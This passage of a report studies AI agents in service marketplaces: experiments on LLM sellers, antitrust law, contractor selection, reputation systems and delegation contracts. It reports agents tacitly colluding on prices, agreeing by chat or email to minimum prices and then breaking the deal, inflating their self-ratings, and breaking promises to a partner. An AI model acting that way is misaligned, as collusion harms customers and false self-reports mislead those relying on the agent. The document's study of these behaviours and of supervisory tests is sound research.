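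Having five sellers does not always prevent coordination. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 sellers chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and the leading sellers held back output, which kept prices above the competitive level. The evidence comes from only three runs of 300 rounds, and competition in this type of market is usually weaker than when sellers set prices.

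Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a market for 200 rounds and varied which models ran them. The models were the cheapest that four companies offered in September 2026 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model), with reasoning at its lowest setting. Lee ran each mixture of models 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

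| Sellers | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

The third column shows profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level. The GPT sellers charged the most but earned less than they would have under competition, because their high prices drove customers away.

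Prices fell close to the competitive level when all four models were different, but the drop is not statistically significant once Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. Mixing Gemini with Claude produced the most collusive market of all. Buying models from different vendors is therefore weak protection against collusion.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied a market where the seller with the lower price made all the sales, which is closer to bidding for a single job. Agents that set a price every round, after reading the full history including their rival's prices, kept prices well above cost. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and revised their plans every 25 or 50 rounds, ended near the lowest possible prices. When the researchers changed these features separately in a second market, hiding the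 rival's prices and summarising the history made the most difference. They ran each variant only five times and the runs varied widely, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

A marketplace could use this result by keeping losing bids secret, but that would not fully prevent coordination. When only one of two agents could see its rival's prices, that agent sometimes set a high price, and the other learned from its own sales to settle just below it.

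### Divided markets, shared suppliers and private messages

Contractors can also avoid competing by splitting the work, for instance if one takes chemicals and the other clothing. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acted for two firms that could each produce two goods, and they divided the market without communicating. According to Lee's summary, each firm withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. Some of that is ordinary specialisation, so a divided market, like a high price, doesn't prove collusion by itself. The division becomes suspicious if a contractor turns down profitable chemical filings just because they are in its rival's territory.

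Sellers that license the same model may coordinate by accident. All 220 Gemini sellers in Lee's experiment opened at exactly 3.00. A shared pricing supplier can do much more to coordinate prices, because it may collect private data from several rivals and recommend a price to each. Some field evidence suggests that joint adoption matters. Lee reports that Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations in local two-station markets rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. That software predates language-model agents, and the result doesn't depend on the two stations having the same supplier.

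Agents coordinate more easily when they can communicate. Sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) colluded more when they could message each other. A forum post, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, describes models from several developers using an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, although their only instruction was to maximise profit.

Price agreements between AI agents may not last. In July 2026 the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, when all three were buying them for $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14,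 as Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report.

### How closely this resembles a market for agents' services

Coordination should be harder on an open marketplace than in the main price experiments, where sellers faced the same few rivals for hundreds of rounds, with constant costs and no newcomers. On an open marketplace, a new contractor could undercut two that were both bidding $10. Jobs would also differ, so a rival might not be able to tell whether a low bid was a price cut or reflected an easy declaration.

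Other features are less reassuring. Only two or three contractors may be able to file for industrial chemicals, and software could bid on 300 declarations in a week. Fish and colleagues also tried auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Each agent earned an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value when told in the prompt that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often. No agent in these price experiments had to estimate its own chance of failure, so nobody yet knows how tacit collusion works among agents whose bids contain large honest errors.

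### What a supervisor can test

Prices above the competitive benchmark do not by themselves prove that agents are coordinating. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment charged more than a monopolist would and gained nothing by it. In MarketBench, GPT models bid high because they underestimated their own chances. When Bichler and colleagues had a conventional learning algorithm called UCB compete against itself, it kept prices near the ceiling, although it cannot reason about a rival.

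A more informative test is whether a seller keeps passing up profit. Suppose a contractor and its rival both bid $10. If each attempt costs the contractor $2, it could nearly double its month's profit by bidding $9.90, and a supervisor should ask why if it declines to do so month after month. The supervisor needs to know the contractor's costs, because if an attempt costs $5.84, the contractor breaks even at $9.80 and would gain nothing from the cut. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops a formal audit of this kind from pricing records and finds that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect high prices that competition does not explain.

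Supervisors can also test how an agent responds to a price cut. If they have access to the agent, they can copy it at some point in its history, show one copy a rival's cut and the other an unchanged price, and compare what the two do next. Any competitive seller may lower its price when a rival does, but the response is suspicious if the agent cuts further than its short-term profit would justify, then returns to the old price once the rival gives in. An agent that doesn't show this pattern may still help keep prices high. Once prices had settled in Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini cut their prices in response to only about one in five new undercuts, yet markets made up of either model kept most of the monopoly gain.

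A third test varies the prompt's wording, the model, the number of sellers, or whether the agent sees its rivals' prices. This test needs many repetitions. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price and half well above it, so three runs could easily give the wrong answer.

Asking an agent whether it will collude is not a reliable test. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, it answered that it would not lead a user into collusion. It is also unclear whether forbidding collusion in the prompt works. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such an instruction, but *Institutional AI* (2026) found that a prohibition in the prompt did much less to stop agents from dividing a market than rules enforced by an outside system during play. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes certifying agents before they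 make market decisions. Evidence from Bichler and colleagues suggests that certification would have to cover the data an agent receives as well as its model and prompt.

### What competition law prohibits

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, such as price fixing and market division. Since 1954, the Supreme Court has held that similar conduct by competitors is not in itself an agreement. Article 101 of the EU treaty also covers "concerted practices", a looser category that still requires contact or mutual understanding. A firm may watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a booking system shared by travel agencies had announced a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew of the announcement and did not distance itself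 from it.

Two agents that agree on a minimum price by email therefore expose their owners to far more legal risk than two that merely learn to leave their prices alone. An owner's ignorance of the emails may not be a defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in May 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance".

American cases on shared pricing software have focused on data and on proof of an agreement. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using rivals' current private data to set rents. Keppo and colleagues interpret their result on data access as support for the theory behind that case. However, the premium they found fell when one seller had less data than the other, whereas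 a ban on pooling would limit both sellers' data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The plaintiffs had by then dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves.

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term (Lathrop GPM, *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms*). Alston & Bird (2025) note that competitor data includes public data. If two contractors feed rivals' published bids into the same pricing agent, that agent could well meet the definition.

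Using a shared pricing algorithm violates California's antitrust statute only if it involves a conspiracy or coercing someone to adopt a recommended price. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* therefore doubts that the law prohibits much that was previously allowed. The larger change may be that plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, which makes early dismissal less likely. Whether federal courts will apply this easier standard is unsettled, according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026). Other states and cities have mostly limited their algorithmic pricing laws to housing, as New York did with its law on residential rents (Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*).

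### Should coordination without communication be unlawful?

This dispute is much older than AI agents. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore how its rivals will react, because any rational seller takes that into account. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high, and that penalties could change that choice.

Software strengthens Posner's side in one respect, because a regulator can rerun an agent's decision with a different rival, which is impossible with an executive's. Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing algorithms with certain collusive properties, whether or not their owners had agreed on anything. Customers pay the same inflated price either way, and a law that applies only when firms communicate gives owners a reason to leave pricing to agents and avoid examining how they set prices.

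The experiments also give reasons for caution. A harmless-looking change of wording can raise prices, so an owner could break such a law without meaning to or noticing. A rule based on price would penalize Lee's GPT sellers, and one based on punishment would miss most of what Claude and Gemini did. For now, the evidence supports measures that require no finding of fault, such as secret bids and limits on pooling rivals' data, more strongly than penalties on tacit collusion itself. Penalties would also have to fall on the right firm. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened highest and did most to keep prices up, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that priced just below it.

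## Choosing which agent to hire

Some of the bids the retailer's agent receives may be too low because of bad estimates, and others too high because sellers coordinate. To choose a contractor despite this, the agent has to find candidates, check who they are, and compare their offers and records. It could also do the job itself.

### Finding candidates and checking who they are

*COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario et al., 2025) describes A2A's Agent Cards as files that list an agent's skills, its network address and how to log in to it. The owner writes the card, so a listed skill such as "customs filing" is the owner's own claim. Public directories help little, since most ERC-8004 registrations do not give a valid service address.

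A poor list of candidates limits every later step in hiring. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Microsoft researchers, simulates a market in which customers' agents look for businesses' agents. The strongest models came close to the best achievable results only when search worked ideally.

The retailer's agent then has to check who it is dealing with. It can send a candidate a random message and ask the candidate to sign it digitally, which shows that the candidate controls the secret key behind its directory entry. The signature does not show which company owns the agent or which model it runs. To confirm the company, the retailer needs a credential, a statement signed by a body it trusts, such as a company register. The retailer's software should check the issuer's signature, the expiry date, whether the issuer has withdrawn the credential, and whether the candidate is its holder.

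In the United States, a business needs a customs broker's licence to file entries for others, so the retailer can reject any contractor whose owner doesn't have one. But Bidder 1 could still pass this check, because the licence belongs to the owner and is no evidence that the owner's agent picks the right tariff codes.

### Comparing the offers

An agent with several offers may not compare them properly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, every model tested had a strong bias towards the first offer it received, and replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The Contract Net Protocol also allowed an agent to accept the first offer, but when contractors have competing owners, this encourages them to bid before they have read the job properly. The retailer's software can instead hold all bids until the deadline and show them together in random order,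 with the wait as the only drawback.

An agent that sees all the bids together can still choose badly. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, had an orchestrator agent choose among a legal delegate, a commercial delegate and a generalist to review a software contract worth $180,000 a year. The contract broke company policy in three places. The decisive breach was in a clause on data storage, and confirming it required a policy database that only the legal delegate could search.

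To choose between the delegates, the orchestrator had only their ratings of their own ability, their estimated turnaround and some background. The prompts gave the generalist, but not the commercial delegate, an incentive to win work. The prompts also encouraged the legal delegate to quote several days, although the orchestrator had 12 hours and had been told it would be judged mainly on meeting the deadline.

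Ma and colleagues ran the test 240 times, with ten models, eight conditions and three runs of each combination. The orchestrator did not choose the legal delegate in 149 runs, or 62%, and the rate ranged from 17% to 92% depending on the model. It sent all but 12 of the misrouted reviews to the generalist. The generalist scored 35% on average for detecting the decisive clause and the legal delegate scored 84%, with half credit for partial detection.

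To measure exaggeration, the researchers converted the delegates' self-ratings of low, medium and high into 0.33, 0.66 and 1, and compared them with how well each delegate did when it reviewed the contract alone (90 reviews in all). The commercial delegate overrated itself most, by 0.148 on average. The generalist did have an incentive to exaggerate, but its average error was only −0.001. A delegator therefore can't identify inflated bids just by looking at which delegates would gain from them.

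These figures depend on a crude conversion of words into numbers, and errors in opposite directions can average out to near zero. The self-ratings also covered all three breaches together, so a generalist could rate itself accurately overall and still be unable to check the most important clause.

Relaxing the orchestrator's deadline had a larger effect than any other change reported. The orchestrator hired the wrong delegate in 23 of 30 runs in the standard condition, but in only 6 with the relaxed deadline. A list of verified capabilities reduced the number from 23 to 16. Letting the delegates revise their bids in competition reduced it to 18, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 40 percentage points to a rise of 3, so competition may not have helped. Competition led the generalist to use more assertive wording in 12 runs and less assertive wording in 7.

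All the runs used the same contract, and the researchers deliberately made the deadline conflict with the need for expertise, so the 62% is not an estimate of how often agents choose badly in general. Still, a retailer that judges its agent by how fast it gets declarations filed creates much the same conflict.

### Scoring price and quality together

In a scoring auction, the buyer announces a formula for trading off price against quality before any bids arrive, and the bidder with the best score wins. Chen and colleagues' error-aware auction is a scoring auction that estimates quality from the bidders' own forecasts. If the retailer doubts that it could collect what bidders owe after a failure, it can estimate quality from past results instead.

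Suppose each contractor charges a flat fee and the retailer bears the $10 loss from a wrong filing. The retailer adds the expected loss from each contractor to that contractor's fee and hires the contractor with the lowest total.

| | Fee | Total using the stated chance | Total using past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | $2.50 | $3.50 | $6.50 |
| Bidder 2 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

If the retailer compares only prices, Bidder 1 wins by 50 cents. If the retailer also considers quality but relies on the stated chances, Bidder 1's lead grows to $1.50. Bidder 2 wins only when the retailer uses past results. Bidder 1 would then have to charge less than $1 to win, which is under half the cost of an attempt.

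The weight given to quality should depend on the job. If a wrong filing costs $1, Bidder 1 is the better choice, at $2.90 against $3.20, but if it costs $1,000, the fees hardly matter.

A formula with fixed weights cannot adjust in this way. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a gig-work platform called AI-Work. Apart from some random variation, its score is

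reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4.

If past success rates are used as the reputations, this rule also picks Bidder 2. But Bidder 1 could win by cutting its fee to $1.94, whether a mistake costs $10 or $1,000.

Bidding low worked well under this rule. Chiu and colleagues had eight language models, most of them from 2025, and two simple programs compete for 16 jobs a round over 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B won the most work, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly better reputation but won 11%, with winning bids that averaged 73% of the budget.

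Publishing the winning prices lowered bids further, from 71% of the budget to 61% on average across many versions of the market. Agents also tended to spend less time on training that would have improved their later work, though this effect was weaker and less consistent. Keeping bids secret makes coordination harder, but these results suggest that the buyer may also pay more and get better work.

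A marketplace can also make the match itself. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared free negotiation with central matching, in which both sides submit rankings and a fixed procedure pairs them. Central matching generally gave more efficient results and left fewer pairs who preferred each other to the partners they got. The result still depends on the rankings, so if the retailer's agent puts Bidder 1 first, the procedure will match it with Bidder 1 where possible.

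### A simulated market with reputations

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents repeatedly hired one another. The agents were built on five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and each had one of five skills, such as data science. Every agent delegated tasks and bid on other agents' tasks. Each bid was secret and included a price and a written proposal. The delegator chose on price, proposal and reputation, inspected the finished work without seeing its true score, and paid between half and all of the agreed price. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. The researchers ran each version of the market ten times, for 24 rounds each time.

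Some model families gradually became net contractors and others mostly handed out work, although no rule assigned these roles. Agents often hired each other, and the share of these two-way links was far above the roughly 8% expected by chance. Even so, trade became less concentrated over time and spread across more pairs of agents.

An agent's reputation in Diagon shows what share of the agreed price it has paid as a delegator and received as a contractor. Agents that paid more fully as delegators tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44). Good payers may have attracted better contractors, or richer agents may have found it easier to pay in full.

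A contractor's payment record is a doubtful guide to its quality, because the delegators were poor judges. They recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above zero and below half marks, payment was only weakly related to quality (a correlation of 0.16). They also underpaid 14% of adequate work, and each underpayment lowered the contractor's reputation, so a future client would see a poor record and could not tell that the work had been adequate.

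Showing agents which model family they were dealing with had the largest effect. Trade between families fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved overall. A retailer that verifies a contractor's model might therefore do better to record the model but hide it from the agent that chooses the contractor.

### How track records mislead

A platform has to decide how much a short record counts. Chiu and colleagues use a standard method that in effect adds a few imaginary jobs at the market's average success rate:

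rating = (successes + *W* × *a*) / (jobs + *W*),

where *a* is the average and *W* is the number of imaginary jobs. Suppose the average is 70% and *W* is 10. A newcomer with five successes in five jobs gets a rating of 80%, just below the 84% of an established contractor with 85 successes in 100. If *W* is 1, the newcomer gets 95% and overtakes it.

Under this method, any contractor with a below-average rating gains by registering again under a new name. Bidder 1 would immediately go from about 60% to 70%. The platform can attach the record to a verified company instead of an agent's name, but this means more paperwork, and a determined owner can form another company. Or it can start every newcomer at the bottom, so that a new name never helps. This puts honest new contractors at a disadvantage, but Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argued in 2001 that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable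 when new identities are easy to get.

An owner can also give its agents a good record by hiring them itself. The fictitious x402 payments show that a platform shouldn't treat every payment as evidence of a satisfied customer. If the platform counts only ratings from verified buyers with no link to the contractor, it will exclude some genuine ratings along with the fake ones.

A weak contractor can look strong if most of its jobs were easy. Suppose one contractor got 86 of 90 clothing declarations right and 5 of 10 chemical ones, for an overall rate of 91%. Another got all 10 of its clothing declarations right and 70 of 90 chemical ones, for 80%. The second is the better choice for declaring a drum of solvent. The orchestrator in the EAIR test had a similarly misleading record to judge from, because the generalist had been praised for contract summaries, not legal reviews.

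The remedy is to keep a separate record for each type of job, as AI-Work did. This also left room for specialists. When Chiu and colleagues ran the market with agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64. However, each record covers fewer jobs and so provides less evidence.

A contractor's record may also reflect a model it no longer uses. Suppose a contractor with 180 successes in 200 jobs switches to a cheaper model that succeeds 60% of the time. After ten more jobs, its lifetime success rate is still about 89%. AI-Work gives old results less weight each time a new one arrives. In one simulation, the reduction was 15% per result, which would lower this contractor's rating to about 66% after ten jobs. But a rating that discounts old results this quickly is based on the equivalent of about a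 dozen jobs, so the rating of a steady contractor with an 80% success rate would typically be off by 11 points in either direction. The platform could instead restart the record whenever the model changes, but this would rely on owners to report changes and penalise those who upgrade to a better model.

Finally, hiring agents by their track records can shut newcomers out. A busy human broker turns work away, which gives other brokers a chance, but software can take many jobs at once, so the contractor with the best rating may never need to refuse one. In AI-Work's random-agent simulations, the agents with the best reputations took a larger share of the work when each agent could handle more jobs at a time.

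A retailer can give new contractors some low-risk filings or test them on old declarations with known answers. A test of fifty declarations at $2 each costs $100. If the retailer finds a contractor that saves $2 per filing, it recovers the $100 after fifty filings, but in many tests it will find nobody better.

### Doing the work oneself

The retailer's agent can compare itself with the bidders by calculating the same total for its own work. If its own attempt costs $3 and succeeds 70% of the time, the total is $6, compared with $5 for Bidder 2. But asking for bids, reading them and checking the contractor also cost money. If that adds $2, hiring Bidder 2 for one declaration costs $7, so the agent should do the job itself. If one round of bidding covers ten declarations, the overhead is 20 cents each, and hiring is cheaper at $5.20 per declaration.

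In Diagon, Liu and colleagues found that a contract for a single task could not cover the cost of the agents' own deliberation, so they made each contract last for ten tasks. Under these longer contracts, each completed task produced 1.58 times as much value, after computing costs, as when agents did their own tasks. Much of the gain probably came from passing work to agents with the right skill. The comparison also counts only completed tasks, and contractors could choose not to bid on unattractive ones.

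Agents often overestimate their own chance of success, so they keep too much work for themselves. If the retailer's agent puts its chance of success at 90% instead of 70%, its total appears to be $4 and it won't hire anyone.

An agent that never hires other agents doesn't learn what it could gain by hiring them. Bhatt and colleagues tested a rule that compares the cost of doing a task with the cost of outsourcing it, using 240 tasks and two models that are now old, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule cut costs by 1.9% when it always took the option that looked best, and by 20.3% when it sometimes chose at random. The researchers consider this dependence on random choices a weakness of their method. A retailer should not allow random choices for dangerous cargo.

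### What a supervisor can require

A supervisor can limit which contractors the agent may consider. In the EAIR test, the orchestrator still chose the wrong delegate in more than half of the runs when it had a list of verified capabilities. It is therefore safer for software to remove unqualified candidates before the agent sees the bids. An approved list does this, but it excludes good contractors that are not yet known, and someone has to keep it up to date. The retailer should retest a contractor when its model changes and require it to use only approved subcontractors.

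Ma and colleagues also tried requiring evidence that the particular contract had been legally reviewed before anyone could approve it. In 20 new runs with one model, the agents escalated every contract and signed none. All the contracts were defective, so the test does not show how often this requirement would delay a sound one.

A concentration limit caps the share of work that goes to any one contractor. Suppose Bidder 2's total is $5 and the next best contractor's is $5.50. Sending 30% of the declarations to that contractor adds 15 cents to the average cost, and a bad update at Bidder 2 can then affect only the other 70%. The supervisor should set a similar limit for each underlying model, because contractors that use the same model can all fail together. Software can enforce this limit without telling the hiring agent which model each contractor uses.

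The agent should also record its reasons before it awards the job. The record should list every candidate with its fee, its results on this type of job, the number of jobs those results cover and its score. If the agent does not pick the candidate with the best score, it should state why. The contractor's name and model version should stay attached to the finished work. In the EAIR test, the reviewer's identity reached the person or agent approving the contract in only 9 of 240 runs, largely because the summary form had no field for it.

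The easiest measure may be to let the agent ask for more time, since the deadline caused so many of the bad choices in that test. For example, if a shipment arrives on Thursday, a qualified contractor that needs two days is a good choice on Monday.

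## Contract terms and limits on authority

The retailer has chosen Bidder 2 but isn't committed until the two agree on a contract. A short contract such as "file this declaration for $5.50" could lead to disputes, for example over whether Bidder 2 has earned its money when the automatic validator accepts the form or only when customs accepts the tariff code. A fuller contract covers eight matters.

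| Term | Example for one declaration |
|---|---|
| Task | Declare the 400 chairs on one invoice, including the choice of tariff code |
| Acceptance test | The validator passes the form, and customs does not correct the code within 30 days |
| Price | $5.50 for a correct declaration; the contractor pays $10 for a wrong one |
| Deadline | 6 p.m. on Wednesday |
| Resources | Read access to this invoice and the product file, and nothing else |
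| Subcontracting | Translation only, by an approved agent |
| Reporting | A message when the form is ready, or at once if a document is missing |
| Cancellation | The retailer pays $1 if it cancels after work has begun |

The acceptance test usually needs the most thought. A 30-day wait catches more wrong codes than the validator does, but Bidder 2 waits a month to be paid unless a third party holds the payment.

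Tomašev and colleagues suggest further terms for when a contract runs into trouble. The parties can agree to renegotiate after outside events that neither foresaw, or name a backup contractor that takes over if the first misses a checkpoint. A contractor that drops out could owe the difference between its price and its replacement's. If Bidder 2 withdraws and the replacement charges $7, Bidder 2 would owe the retailer $1.50.

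Reporting gets harder when Bidder 2 subcontracts, because the retailer has no contract with the translator and may not know who it is. Tomašev and colleagues propose that Bidder 2 check the translator's work and send the retailer a signed summary. The retailer then depends on Bidder 2's ability to check translations, which a third party could certify.

### Splitting a job until each part can be checked

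Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until an available method, such as an automated test, can check each part.

The retailer could split a declaration into translating the invoice, copying the quantities, calculating the duty and choosing the tariff code. Software can check the copying and the arithmetic, and a second translator can check the translation. Choosing the tariff code still takes judgement, but a customs broker has to review only that field instead of the whole form.

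Splitting the task further may not help with the code. If a product could count as either furniture or a toy, one contractor can establish what it is made of and another how people use it. Someone must still weigh those facts and choose the code, and that choice is as hard to check as before. Other tasks are hard to split because their quality depends on the whole. For example, every chapter of a market report can pass a fact check even if the chapters contradict each other.

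The assembled form can also be wrong even when each contractor has done its own part correctly. One contractor may report a weight in pounds, and the next may accurately copy the number into a field for kilograms. The retailer therefore needs to test the assembled form as well as its parts. Each extra contract also requires more bidding and checking.

Under a strict ban on delegating work that can't be checked, the retailer's own agent would have to do that work, and the result would be no easier to check. It seems better to name a person to judge whether the work is acceptable, and to pay for that person's time.

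### Budgets along a delegation chain

An agent that pays for computing as it goes can run up a bill without finishing anything. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. The loop ran unnoticed for eleven days and cost $47,000.

Ye and Tan define a contract by seven parts: the input, the required output, the skills and tools the agent may use, a resource budget, a time limit, the criteria for success, and the conditions that end the contract. The budget can cap tokens, web searches and money separately, and exceeding any cap ends the contract. Every active contract ends in one of four recorded states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside.

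This definition doesn't include a price for the contractor's work or compensation for either side. Ye and Tan reason that penalties have little effect on an agent that exists for a single task, so a monitoring program halts the agent instead. That works when one company owns all the agents, but separate owners also need to agree on price and compensation.

Each success criterion has a weight, and the contract counts as fulfilled once the weights of the criteria met add up to a set threshold. Suppose a complete form has a weight of 0.4, correct sums 0.3 and the right tariff code 0.3, with a threshold of 0.7. A complete declaration with correct sums would pass even with the wrong code, so the retailer should make the code compulsory instead of giving it a weight.

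For delegation chains, Ye and Tan add a conservation rule that the agents together may not spend more than the original budget. The delegator can divide the budget equally, by estimated difficulty or by request, and typically keeps 10–15% in reserve. Any unused money returns to the pool.

Suppose the retailer gives its agent $100 for a batch of declarations. The agent hires contractor A to translate and contractor B to file, and B subcontracts the chemical products to C.

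| | Received | Kept for own work | Passed on | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent | $100 | $0 | $90 | $10 |
| Contractor A | $30 | $30 | $0 | $0 |
| Contractor B | $60 | $35 | $20 | $5 |
| Subcontractor C | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 |

C's $20 comes out of B's $60, so the amounts kept for work and the reserves add up to $100. The software has to subtract each grant before it allows the next. If it only checked that no single grant exceeded $60, B could promise $60 to each of two subcontractors.

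If A finishes for $22, the other $8 goes back to the retailer's agent, which then has $18 in reserve. Now suppose C overruns and spends $28. B's side of the job costs $63 instead of $60, the reserve covers the extra $3, and the total is $85.

Overruns happen because a monitor can count the tokens in a model's response only after the model finishes it. One agent in Ye and Tan's experiments used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. If A, B and C all overran by 40%, they would spend $119. To enforce a firm limit, the monitor must stop each agent while its remaining budget still covers the most expensive step it could take next, which is possible only if the length of each response is capped.

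If the contractors charge fixed prices instead, the $100 limit should apply to the total the retailer's agent has promised to pay, including cancellation fees. In either case, the rule limits spending but not harm. For example, C could stay within its $20 budget but misdeclare a drum of solvent, leaving the retailer with a $20,000 fine.

### What the budget experiments found

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, models from 2025.

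| Tasks | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programming problems | At most 50,000 tokens and 3 rounds of revision, against no token limit and 6 rounds | Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461; success went from 60.0% to 52.9% |
| 50 research reports, each by three agents | Budgets shared out from 100,000 tokens, against no budgets | Allocations never exceeded the total |
| 50 logic puzzles | Limits of 30, 60 and 90 seconds, with more reasoning at each step | Success of 70%, 76% and 86% |
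| 24 crisis messages | A quality threshold and a limit on rounds, against neither | 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality |

In the programming test, runs with limits used an average of only 7% of their 50,000-token allowance, so the token cap can rarely have stopped a run. The limit on rounds and the reminders of the remaining budget probably did more, but the experiment does not separate their effects. Token use varied enormously without limits, so most of the saving may have come from preventing a few runaway jobs.

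The limited agents solved 37 of the 70 problems and the others solved 42. That difference isn't statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. If the success rate really fell by 7.1 percentage points and each failure cost $10, the added failures would cost an average of 71 cents per job, which could easily exceed the saving on tokens.

The research test had no violations, but this was almost guaranteed because the software checked the allocations against the total. Quality varied much less across runs with budgets than across unlimited runs, mostly because one unlimited run failed completely. Excluding that run reduces the ratio of the variances from 26.7 to 1.4.

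The puzzle results may reflect the time limits more than the agents' reasoning. The agents timed out on 26% of puzzles with the 30-second limit and 10% with the 90-second limit. If timeouts counted as failures, that 16-point difference equals the whole gain in success.

The strongest argument for limits is that an agent without them may never finish its job. In the crisis test, one unlimited agent kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while its limited counterpart completed the same job.

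### Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

Software can enforce a budget without the contractor's cooperation. A promise to do something later is harder to enforce, because whoever benefits first can then refuse to do their part. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could solve this problem by writing their own contracts.

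In the game, two agents cross a board of 16 squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each move. One starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. An agent scores 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for each chip it has left, but nothing if it doesn't reach the goal. Depending on the board, both agents, only one, or neither can reach the goal without help. In the main version, an agent may promise to pay for the other's later moves and then break the promise.

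The researchers compared three kinds of contract, each negotiated before the first move. In the first, the agents agreed which squares each would pay for, a judge model turned the agreement into structured data, and both agents had to accept the result. The game then made the transfers automatically. The second kind also covered payments for squares, but it was recorded only as the conversation, which the judge reread at every move to decide whether the agreement applied. In the third, the agents agreed to share their points for finishing.

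| | Games in which both agents finished | Share of the highest possible joint score |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 60% | 77% |
| Squares, enforced by code | 79% | 89% |
| Squares, interpreted from the conversation | 57% | 75% |
| Shared points, enforced by code | 62% | 78% |

These are averages over six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each playing against a copy of itself. Most models played each board once with each type of contract.

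Contracts helped most when the partner was unreliable. In a further test on boards where neither agent could finish alone, Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of its 133 promises to GPT-4.1. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 0 points when it moved first and 3.2 when it moved second. With the code version of the contract, its averages rose to 54 and 48.5, and Qwen's scores rose too. Against Haiku, which kept every promise, GPT-4.1 scored about 70 without a contract and about 60 with one. A contract can slightly lower scores when the other party would have cooperated anyway.

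The gains also went mainly to the weaker agent. On boards where only one agent needed help, the code version raised that agent's average score by 68%, while the stronger agent had no significant gain. Overall, agents accepted 86% of contracts, even though they were instructed to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. A retailer's agent could likewise sign a contract that benefits the other parties but not the retailer.

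The conversational contracts did worst on boards where neither agent could finish alone. Both agents finished in 46% of those games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with the code version. The judge doesn't appear to be the main reason. Wyse and colleagues found only 3 errors among the 1,155 moves it approved, but checking approvals would miss any moves it wrongly refused.

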